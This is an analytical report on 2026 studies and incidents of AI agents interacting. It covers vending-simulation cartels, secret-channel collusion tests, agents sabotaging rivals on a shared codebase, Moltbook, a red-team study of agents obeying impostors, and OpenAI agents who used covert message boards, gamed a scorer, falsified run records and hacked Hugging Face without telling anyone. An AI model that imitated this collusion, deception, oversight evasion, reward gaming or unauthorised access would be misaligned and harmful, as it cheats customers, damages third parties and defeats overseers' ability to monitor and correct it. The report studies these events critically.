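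Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena and raised the price of bottled water to $3. A later contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 shows that an agent can propose a cartel in order to cheat on it. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If all customers bought from the cheapest machine, Sol would have given up one cent of its 65-cent margin per bottle and roughly tripled its sales.

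TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Agents kept agreeing to new truces after so many betrayals, so they were clearly not punishing cheats permanently, and an agent loses little by cheating when its rivals forgive it. The simulation also had a fixed end, so agents that reasoned strictly from game theory would never have trusted a price agreement. The agents may have been copying how businesses behave rather than calculating.

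Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. The new model made much less money in Vending-Bench 2, finishing the year with $2,992 at the "max" effort setting and $5,787 at the "high" setting, compared with $10,937 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7. It also fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

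Removing the training seems to have reduced deception more than price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model no longer lied about refunds or put pressure on rivals' supplies, but still fixed prices, though less than its predecessors. Anthropic had named dishonesty as an effect of the training and did not mention price-fixing. Price-fixing may have persisted because an agent can do it without lying, and a model that knows some economics and is told to maximise profit can think of it without special training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the training.

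The improvement did not last. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five Arena runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. The Arena runs also show that one agent can start a cartel if the others are willing to join, so it is not enough for most models to avoid proposing one.

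Tests of a model's general conduct may not reveal how it behaves as a competitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as the company's most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit. The same model broke 11 truces and, according to TechRepublic, also invented supplier bids, ignored refunds, and moved towards price-fixing again after noting that it could be illegal.

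### Secret deals within a team

Agents can collude when they are supposed to be on the same team, as well as when they are competing sellers. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated jobs such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software tasks and scheduling meetings. The researchers told all the agents to maximise a shared score, then gave two of them a secret channel and looked for signs that the pair favoured itself.

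They measured this through regret, which is how much better an agent could have done by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. For example, if each member of the pair missed out on one point and each of the others on three, the advantage is two. Separately, a language model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues compared the results with runs that had no secret channel, for 19 models:

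| What the pair received | Models in which the pair's advantage rose | Models in which the message rating rose by at least one point |
|---|---|---|
| A secret channel | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| A secret channel and instructions to maximise the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The counts in the first row are too weak to support Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend to collude without prompting. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in about half of the models, and it would rise in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra way to communicate. In one of their examples of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. Two colleagues who did this would probably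 do better than the rest of their team, but most managers would consider it acceptable.

There is much stronger evidence that agents collude when told to. Some agents discussed plans to collude in their messages but then often chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore raise false alarms in the first case and miss the collusion in the second.

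A coalition's power also depended on the jobs its members held. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources reliably got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments sometimes failed. Colluders influenced the rest of the team more consistently by presenting a poor choice as helpful advice than by claiming authority or trading favours. Auditing the secret channel and checking claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion. However, the audit assumes the investigator already knows which agents belong to the coalition, and that may be the hardest thing to discover outside a laboratory.

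### A turf war over one codebase

After seeing related behaviour in real use, Anthropic designed an experiment in which agents could not satisfy all their users. It gave three copies of the same model access to one machine running a Python program. Each copy had instructions to move the program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

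Whichever model they ran, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as harmless software or as another agent's. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Sabotage was a subtask in the sense used earlier, because each agent had a job to finish and another agent kept undoing it.

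Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours |
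| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, mostly within two hours |

In many of the truces, the agents apologized to each other in writing, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly. Anthropic blames the poor results of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the models repeatedly failing to consider others' goals. A better understanding of other agents helped end the conflict in this experiment, whereas in the pricing game it helped the agents exploit their customers.

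The 98% figure understates how forcefully Mythos 5 acted. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access and recognised that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless fight that could make the live system unusable. More capable models can take forceful action faster, so they can do more damage before they agree to a truce, and on a live system a later apology would not restore lost orders.

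### Truces that users did not agree to

A truce can also fail the people the agents work for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents decided to hold a contest in which each would build its version of the program and the fastest would win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself against being seen to shop for a convenient one. Rust won, and the other two agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

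Anthropic counts an ending like this as a truce, and it is better than sabotage. But two of the three users lost the project without anyone asking them. A user might have wanted a slower language because it was the only one the staff could maintain, and a speed contest would not measure that. The agents also had no authority to decide whose instructions should prevail. This is close to collusion as defined earlier, since the agents cooperated in a way that some of their principals would not have wanted.

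The canal conference could go wrong in the same way. Suppose another society's agent also needs the hall in Leeds on 16 May, and the two agents agree to give it to the event with more registrations. The history society might learn only that the hall was unavailable. A better truce would stop the dispute, leave both bookings open and report the conflict to both societies. That takes longer, and the report may go unanswered for hours if nobody is watching the run. An agent trained to finish its work without help therefore has a reason to settle the matter itself.

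### How far the games carry over

Some differences between real markets and these games make collusion easier, and others make it harder. Not all customers will switch sellers to save a penny, which makes cheating on a cartel less profitable and the cartel easier to hold together. But sellers have different costs, new competitors can undercut them, and price-fixing can bring heavy penalties. A company would ideally also give its pricing agent instructions about the law, whereas the Arena rewarded profit and threatened the losers with shutdown. TechRepublic rightly cautions that the simulation does not prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

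The best real-world evidence of collusion still comes from the German petrol stations described earlier, but their pricing programs were not language models and did not send one another proposals. None of the experiments by Anthropic, Andon Labs or Nakamura and colleagues documents language-model agents fixing prices for real customers. In a different setting, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together to cheat on a test, against their developer's wishes.

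Agents in a workplace can come into conflict when just two employees give their agents incompatible jobs on the same system. This requires much less than a cartel, which forms only if several companies hand their pricing to agents that can observe one another. Anthropic had seen behaviour of this kind in deployment before it built the experiment, though it has not published how often it happened or how much damage it did.

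## Networks of agents with different owners

If two employees' agents conflict over a server, the employees can take the dispute to a manager, and their company can read both agents' logs. Owners who don't know each other have neither option. If the history society's agent gets a message from a sender claiming to be the hall's booking agent, the society can inspect only its own side of the exchange. It cannot tell who runs the other agent, what instructions that agent has, or whether a person typed the message. The society can switch off its own agent, but that won't stop the other agent or any third agent that either of them has messaged.

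Most of the experiments described so far avoided these problems, because one team ran all the agents and kept all the records. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, brought together agents belonging to thousands of people who did not know one another.

### How agents joined and posted

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in communities on particular topics, and people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents ran on the open-source program OpenClaw. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the owner gives the agent a "skill", a file of instructions. The instructions include adding Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a list of jobs that OpenClaw has the agent go through at regular intervals. At each check, the agent downloads more instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, reading the feed and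 perhaps commenting or posting. Registering an agent takes a single request and no proof of identity. A person then confirms the agent by email and with a post on X.

The agents could therefore choose what to write, but Moltbook had supplied much of the prompt. In its file, Moltbook urged them to "be the friend who shows up" and suggested topics, including the life of an agent and something the agent had done for "your human". The file was also the source of the phrase "my human", which struck observers because agents used it so often. Whoever controlled Moltbook's server could also change each agent's instructions at that agent's next check, without any agent having to persuade another.

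### Millions registered, thousands active

Counts of Moltbook's agents differ by a factor of more than 200, mainly because they measure different things. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* gives the total Moltbook claimed by the time Meta bought it in March. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, counted agents that had posted or started a community in the first few days. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted authors over a slightly longer period, and also reports findings from the security company Wiz, which discovered that Moltbook's database was open to anyone.

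| What the count includes | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | About 2.8 million | March | Moltbook, reported by TechRadar |
| Registered agents | About 1.5 million | Around 31 January | Moltbook, reported by Li |
| Human accounts behind those 1.5 million | About 17,000 | Around 31 January | Wiz, reported by Li |
| Agents that had posted or started a community | 12,684 | 31 January | Jiang and colleagues |
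| Agents that had written something | 22,020 | 5 February | Li |
| Agents with at least three posts | 7,807 | 5 February | Li |

The registration figures are a poor measure of activity, since one person could register any number of agents. Security researcher Gal Nagli wrote that he had created 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. Only about 1.5% of the 1.5 million registered agents had written anything by 5 February.

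Even the active accounts did not all act independently. Four of them wrote 32% of all comments, almost entirely on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. Votes are also an unreliable guide to opinion. The most popular post had 316,857 upvotes when fewer than 13,000 agents had posted or started a community. Some of the voters may have been agents that read and voted but didn't post, but a script with many accounts could produce the same total.

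### Did agents found a religion and turn against people?

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to have developed beliefs of their own. Some preached "Crustafarianism", a religion about lobsters and shedding shells. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes a thread called "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge", which accused humans of using agents as slaves. One owner claimed that his agent had invented the religion and built a website for it while he slept.

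An agent's name on a post was weak evidence that the agent had written it. Moltbook's open database let anyone post as any agent until the site went offline on 31 January to fix the flaw. Owners could also always tell their agents what to post.

Li tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean:

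| Intervals between posts, in minutes | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 31, 29 | 30 | 0.7 | About 0.02 |
| 2, 5, 180, 40 | 56.75 | 72.7 | About 1.3 |

*Form Without Function* describes a check every 30 minutes and Li describes one every four hours or more, but this difference does not matter because the measure is a ratio. Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting autonomously and a value above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

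Li's data covered 91,792 posts, but the test needs at least three posts per agent, so about 65% of the agents could not be classified. Of the rest, 26.5% were regular, 36.8% were irregular and 36.7% fell in between. Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted wide attention. The first posts about the religion, consciousness and cryptocurrency came from irregular agents. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the middle range, with a value of 0.88. The agents that started the other two themes, a secret language and "my human", had posted too little to classify. Li concludes that people were behind the overwhelming majority of these stories.

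The test can't support a conclusion that strong. Only four of the six originators could be classified, and four agents picked at random from those with enough posts would include no regular one about 29% of the time (0.735⁴). An agent can also look irregular without human help if it doesn't post at every check. If it posts at random after a fraction p of its checks, its coefficient of variation will be about √(1 − p), so an agent that posts after one check in five would score about 0.89, almost the same as the author of the first anti-human post.

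The shutdown causes another problem. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 68-hour gap among ten intervals, has a coefficient of variation of 1.85 and so looks strongly human-prompted. Li does not mention removing this gap from the calculation. If the gap stayed in, it also undermines one of Li's main checks, which found that 88% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 37% overall. Li interprets this as people returning before autonomous agents did, but any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown would have the gap in its record, which could also make it look irregular.

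The test can also fail in the other direction, since an owner can write an interest in lobster religion into an agent's personality file and then leave the agent to post on schedule. Li acknowledges that the study had no posts of known origin to check the method against.

There is better evidence that hostility to people was rare and came from few sources. Li's keyword search found anti-human themes in 0.43% of posts before the shutdown and 0.14% after it. These figures are too low, because the keywords would have missed slogans such as "No more humans". But Jiang and colleagues found that a single agent, Hackerclaw, had posted 4,535 near-identical messages built around such slogans, often seconds apart. These messages made up a tenth of all the posts they collected, but they don't show that hostility was widespread, because they came from one account. Even a hostile post from an unprompted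 agent would show little about its goals. The programmer Simon Willison argued that agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. Moltbook therefore provides no good evidence that agents turned against people, although it remains uncertain who started the religion.

### Posts that are dangerous whoever wrote them

An agent may follow a harmful instruction whether a person or another agent wrote it. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 44,376 posts by topic and level of harm. It rated 73% of them safe overall, but the share was 93% for technology, 50% for abstract opinions and 40% for politics.

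The most serious category, malicious posts, included scams and attempts to extract passwords, and made up 1.4% of the total (633 posts). Posts about tokens, trading and other economic matters were 9% of all posts but about 40% of the malicious ones. One malicious post imitated a system alert and told agents to publish their secret keys within ten minutes or lose their connection. The model's labels matched those of human reviewers for about 92% of a sample of 381 posts. The figures for malicious posts are the least certain, because a random sample of that size would contain only five or six of them.

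*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examines posts that might lead other agents to act. Manik and Wang flagged 18.4% of 39,026 posts, and found that replies to these posts were more likely to contain a warning than replies to other posts. They see this as an early form of social regulation among agents. However, they flagged any post that contained even one word or phrase from a list that included "use", "should" and "how to", so most of the flagged advice may have been harmless. They identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which may simply be more common in discussions of software. They also had no evidence of whether any agent followed an instruction or held back because of a warning.

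Agents did react against some obvious attacks. Jiang and colleagues found that a post asking agents to run an outside command was among the ten most downvoted. The downvotes did not protect agents that had already run the command. Agents also rarely discussed anything at length. In Li's data, about 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, and when one agent commented on another's posts, the other commented back on the first agent's posts only about 1% of the time. An instruction can still spread widely without any conversation, because thousands of agents may read the same post.

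The greatest known exposure came from the website itself. According to TechRadar, the open database contained 1.5 million keys to agents' accounts, over 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Anyone with an agent's key could impersonate it, and other agents that had learned to trust it would have had no way to notice. Because Moltbook was a single company, it could at least go offline and replace every key. Going offline stopped the agents from meeting there, but they continued to run on their owners' computers.

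### When strangers give an agent orders

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) could observe agents much more closely than was possible on Moltbook, where nobody could see what happened on an agent's computer after it read a post. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

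The agents often obeyed people who did not own them. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email, then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after asking for confirmation it wiped its email set-up instead. Shapira and colleagues write that Ash deleted its owner's "entire mail server", but it had removed only the local software, which its owner later reinstalled. The secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, although Ash had reported it gone.

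The runaway use of resources was also modest in scale. When a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other, they did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, far fewer than the 27 million that Anthropic's swarm used to look for software flaws. It is worrying, though, that the agents had no condition for stopping and moved on to work nobody had requested, designing a protocol for coordinating agents. In another test, ten emails with large attachments overloaded a mail server, and the agent did not tell its owner about the growing load.

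In the most serious failures, researchers impersonated Ash's owner. One researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where Ash had already refused him. Ash checked the account number and refused again. But when he tried this in a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. He then got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and instructions and to give him administrative access. In a later test, a researcher impersonated the owner in the same way, invented an emergency, and got Ash to email all its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

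Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a written constitution that the researcher could still edit. Later edits led Ash to remove people from the chat server and to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the document to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure how often. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely pursued anything on their own. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to publish a malicious message, disguised as a system update, to other agents. In another case, an agent named Doug noticed that a researcher had made similar requests of it and of a second agent, Mira. Doug warned Mira, which then became more careful. Both agents belonged to the same owner and shared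 a channel, but agents with different owners may have no way to exchange such warnings.

### Identity and responsibility

Even a cautious agent may be unable to verify who it is dealing with. A researcher wrote to two agents, Doug and Mira, from an unfamiliar address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but they confirmed their judgement by asking the account that the impostor had supposedly taken. If an impostor had controlled that account, they would have given the same answer, and the real owner would have been locked out.

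Agents may also judge one another on poor evidence. Ash described the email incident on Moltbook, and an agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, although the researcher had volunteered the secret and asked Ash to delete it.

Shapira and colleagues name five parties who might be to blame in the email case: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of OpenClaw, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open. An agent cannot pay compensation, so in practice people and companies would have to divide the responsibility. Everyone in the laboratory knew who these parties were and could consult the logs, but the victim of a harmful post on Moltbook might not be able to find out who had requested it.

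Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, whose two founders joined Meta's AI research division. The Hans India reports that Meta was interested in a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". A registry would make it easier to find the person behind an agent, but it would not show whether the person or the agent had written a post, and an impostor with a stolen key could still use a verified name. It also would not show what the owner had authorized the agent to do. For example, the history society could confirm that a booking agent belonged to the hall, but not that the hall allowed it to offer a discount.

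At the time of the sale, Meta said existing users could keep using Moltbook for now. In October 2026, ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) listed a new network for agents, The Collectives, which presented itself as an improvement on Moltbook. If agents move between networks, their identities will become harder to check, because a safeguard that relies on one platform's account numbers does not work on another.

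## Agents meant to be isolated that found one another in 2026

The agents on Moltbook met because their owners had signed them up. In 2026 agents also met in tests and training runs where their developers had tried to keep them apart, and in July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI ran all of these agents and kept their logs, which gave it control that Moltbook's users lacked, but it didn't discover its agents' part in the attack until a week after the attack ended.

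Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the other after working inside OpenAI for six days.

### Notes on a shared server

OpenAI's test agents got their software packages from an internal server so that they would not need the internet. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking in.

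Nobody at OpenAI had meant to set an impossible task. The task depended on a file that the agent's environment did not contain, and the agent treated the missing file as an obstacle to get past. By 26 May, agents had also found a way through the server to the internet, partly with information from the notes. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What happened next |
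|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using the server as a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The server failed under the agents' heavy use, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

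Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that the message board existed or that it mattered.

Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but did not change the model. The research model that later led the attack had trained while the board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Agents started a new board on 8 July, two days after the rebuild.

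### Tasks that nobody could complete

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each one, the agent has to use a particular software flaw to reach a secret, or flag. The agents were told that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some of them run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

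Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw offers no way to reach the flag. Its developers put the share at 30% to 40%, according to METR. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks, or 22%, had never been answered correctly by any model. If both figures are right, models must have answered some impossible tasks correctly by a forbidden route.

Some 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Stuck agents looked for other ways forward, and many tried the package server, where they could see signs of other agents at work.

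On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its flaw could not produce the flag and posted a message asking for ideas, which started what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

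Within an hour, one agent on the board suggested how ExploitGym generated its flags, and another later confirmed it with a real one. The agents could have used this to get their flags, submit them and pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned".

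OpenAI had not set up such a check. Most of what the agents did next, including the attack, depended on a false belief. The belief was hard for them to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. The founder stated the belief as fact in its notes to the agent that took over its work.

### How one agent gave work to hundreds

That successor arrived about ten hours after the first message. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger compute budget, so the founder handed over its research. The successor reasoned that it should find a way to delegate, and it became the board's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

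Agents that accepted this work often passed parts of it on. METR looked at 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the organiser. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

Other agents followed the organiser although nobody had put it in charge and it could not start or stop them. In Anthropic's game experiment, by contrast, naming an agent as CEO made little difference. The agents on the board likely followed the organiser partly because they were stuck on the same problem and would all benefit from a way to fool the scorer. The organiser also had the founder's notes, and it could keep working after agents with smaller budgets had finished.

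The agents mainly tried to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version, alter the records of their runs, and learn about or interfere with the grading process. METR believes that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have made some of this progress alone. But the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

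The agents also invented rules for sharing work. An agent could "own" a resource, ask others to hold off on changing it, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and a shared file disappeared. A teammate waited, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent proposed something risky and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

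On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted 19 agents that had published signing keys and 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender, but only if the reader checked it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that gave up their own task

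Some of the experiments could crash an agent's run or make it fail. For example, several agents tried to have grading information sent to the board after they submitted their answers. By then their own runs would be over, so only other agents could benefit.

The organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the information would "save hundreds". The agent had tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, but seems to have gone ahead after reasoning that it should keep its promise. Another agent, which still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, gave in after deciding that its own chance of success was probably near zero.

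An agent in that position has reason to volunteer even if it cares very little about the others. In an invented example, an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.01 of an expected pass, and the others gain three expected passes in total. It should therefore volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/300 of its own. The false belief about the scorer made poisoned agents think they had already failed, so they thought they had little to lose by volunteering.

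Some agents protected their own task. The agent that had first proposed collecting information about the grading prepared a more ambitious version of the plan, then deleted it shortly before submitting its answer. It had estimated that the plan could help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%.

METR found many cases in which agents helped others at no benefit to themselves, and some agents described this as altruistic in their reasoning. Training a model to work in teams might produce the same behavior even if the agents didn't care about one another the way people do. METR couldn't test this because it had no access to the research model.

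### The attack of 11 July

The attack began as a search for information. On 9 July the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of a model's attempts at a similar test, and suggested that the board look for a login. The next morning an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them. (METR mentions two and OpenAI counts 14.)

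Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems, and a few were assigning parts of the attack to the rest. OpenAI found that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several areas. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

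METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of these joined the attack, although some may have done so only briefly. Participation had been about 20% before an agent confirmed that the first break-in worked.

METR had an AI model examine the records of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list their apparent reasons. Most agents had more than one:

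| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or computing resources | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

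Most of the agents thus seem to have joined without being told to. Once a working method was posted on the board, any agent trying to fool the scorer had its own reason to use it.

OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' main motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) had also reported in July. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. In its sample of 100 agents, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR's staff did not have time to check the labels in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might reveal both an answer and how the scorer judged it. Still, METR's explanation fits the events better, because the agents could already produce their flags and had more need to make those flags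 look legitimate than to find another answer.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had ranked as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. The agents had already been losing interest because they had found little about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

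Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert drew OpenAI's attention to other agents that were breaking into its research systems. While investigating, staff found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had reported. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, stopped the tests and made the incident public the next day. It later paused some of its training.

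### What the agents wrote about right and wrong

OpenAI's agents often recognised that their actions were unauthorised, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents, described earlier, mostly treated real systems as part of an exercise. METR had a model search 10 to 30 of the records and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. A typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then carried on because its task was impossible and others were already taking part.

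A few agents held back. One recognised another agent's activity as malicious and took no part in the attack. Another realised that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided to do neither, but it kept using other stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for permission and dropped the plan after another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

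None of the agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. An agent that had found an exposed private key posted a warning on the message board instead.

Refusing therefore did little to protect Hugging Face, because only one of about 700 attackers stayed out and the others could continue without it. The veto had more effect because it used a rule the group already accepted, but that rule could only stop something if an agent chose to ask.

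### How much the investigators could see

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice. They started the first visit with about 80 transcripts, the full records of individual agents' runs. A larger set of about 285 covered only around 30% of the agents' activity. By the third visit they had about 1,300, which covered a little over 90%.

The extra data changed the investigators' conclusions. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, parts of the record did not match what had really run. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed more careful ones. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected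 the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in METR's transcripts, unless the two accounts refer to different logs.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the first message boards in May or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. METR acknowledges that it considered how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators.

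The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had hidden a malicious change behind a harmless description. METR did not notice the model lying but cannot rule that out. The message counts are fairly reliable, because METR could trace nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that sent them. The conclusions about motives and deception are less certain because they depend more on the model's judgement.

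### Message boards on public websites

Agents also used public websites to communicate. On 4 September, four researchers published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on an old German-language wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. Reuters reported a lower figure, about 15,000 edits, possibly in part because the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history.

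The agents were doing timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They might have 15 minutes for the first question but only about a minute for each later one, with long breaks in between, so saved answers from other agents were very useful. OpenAI had apparently meant to let the agents read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to post.

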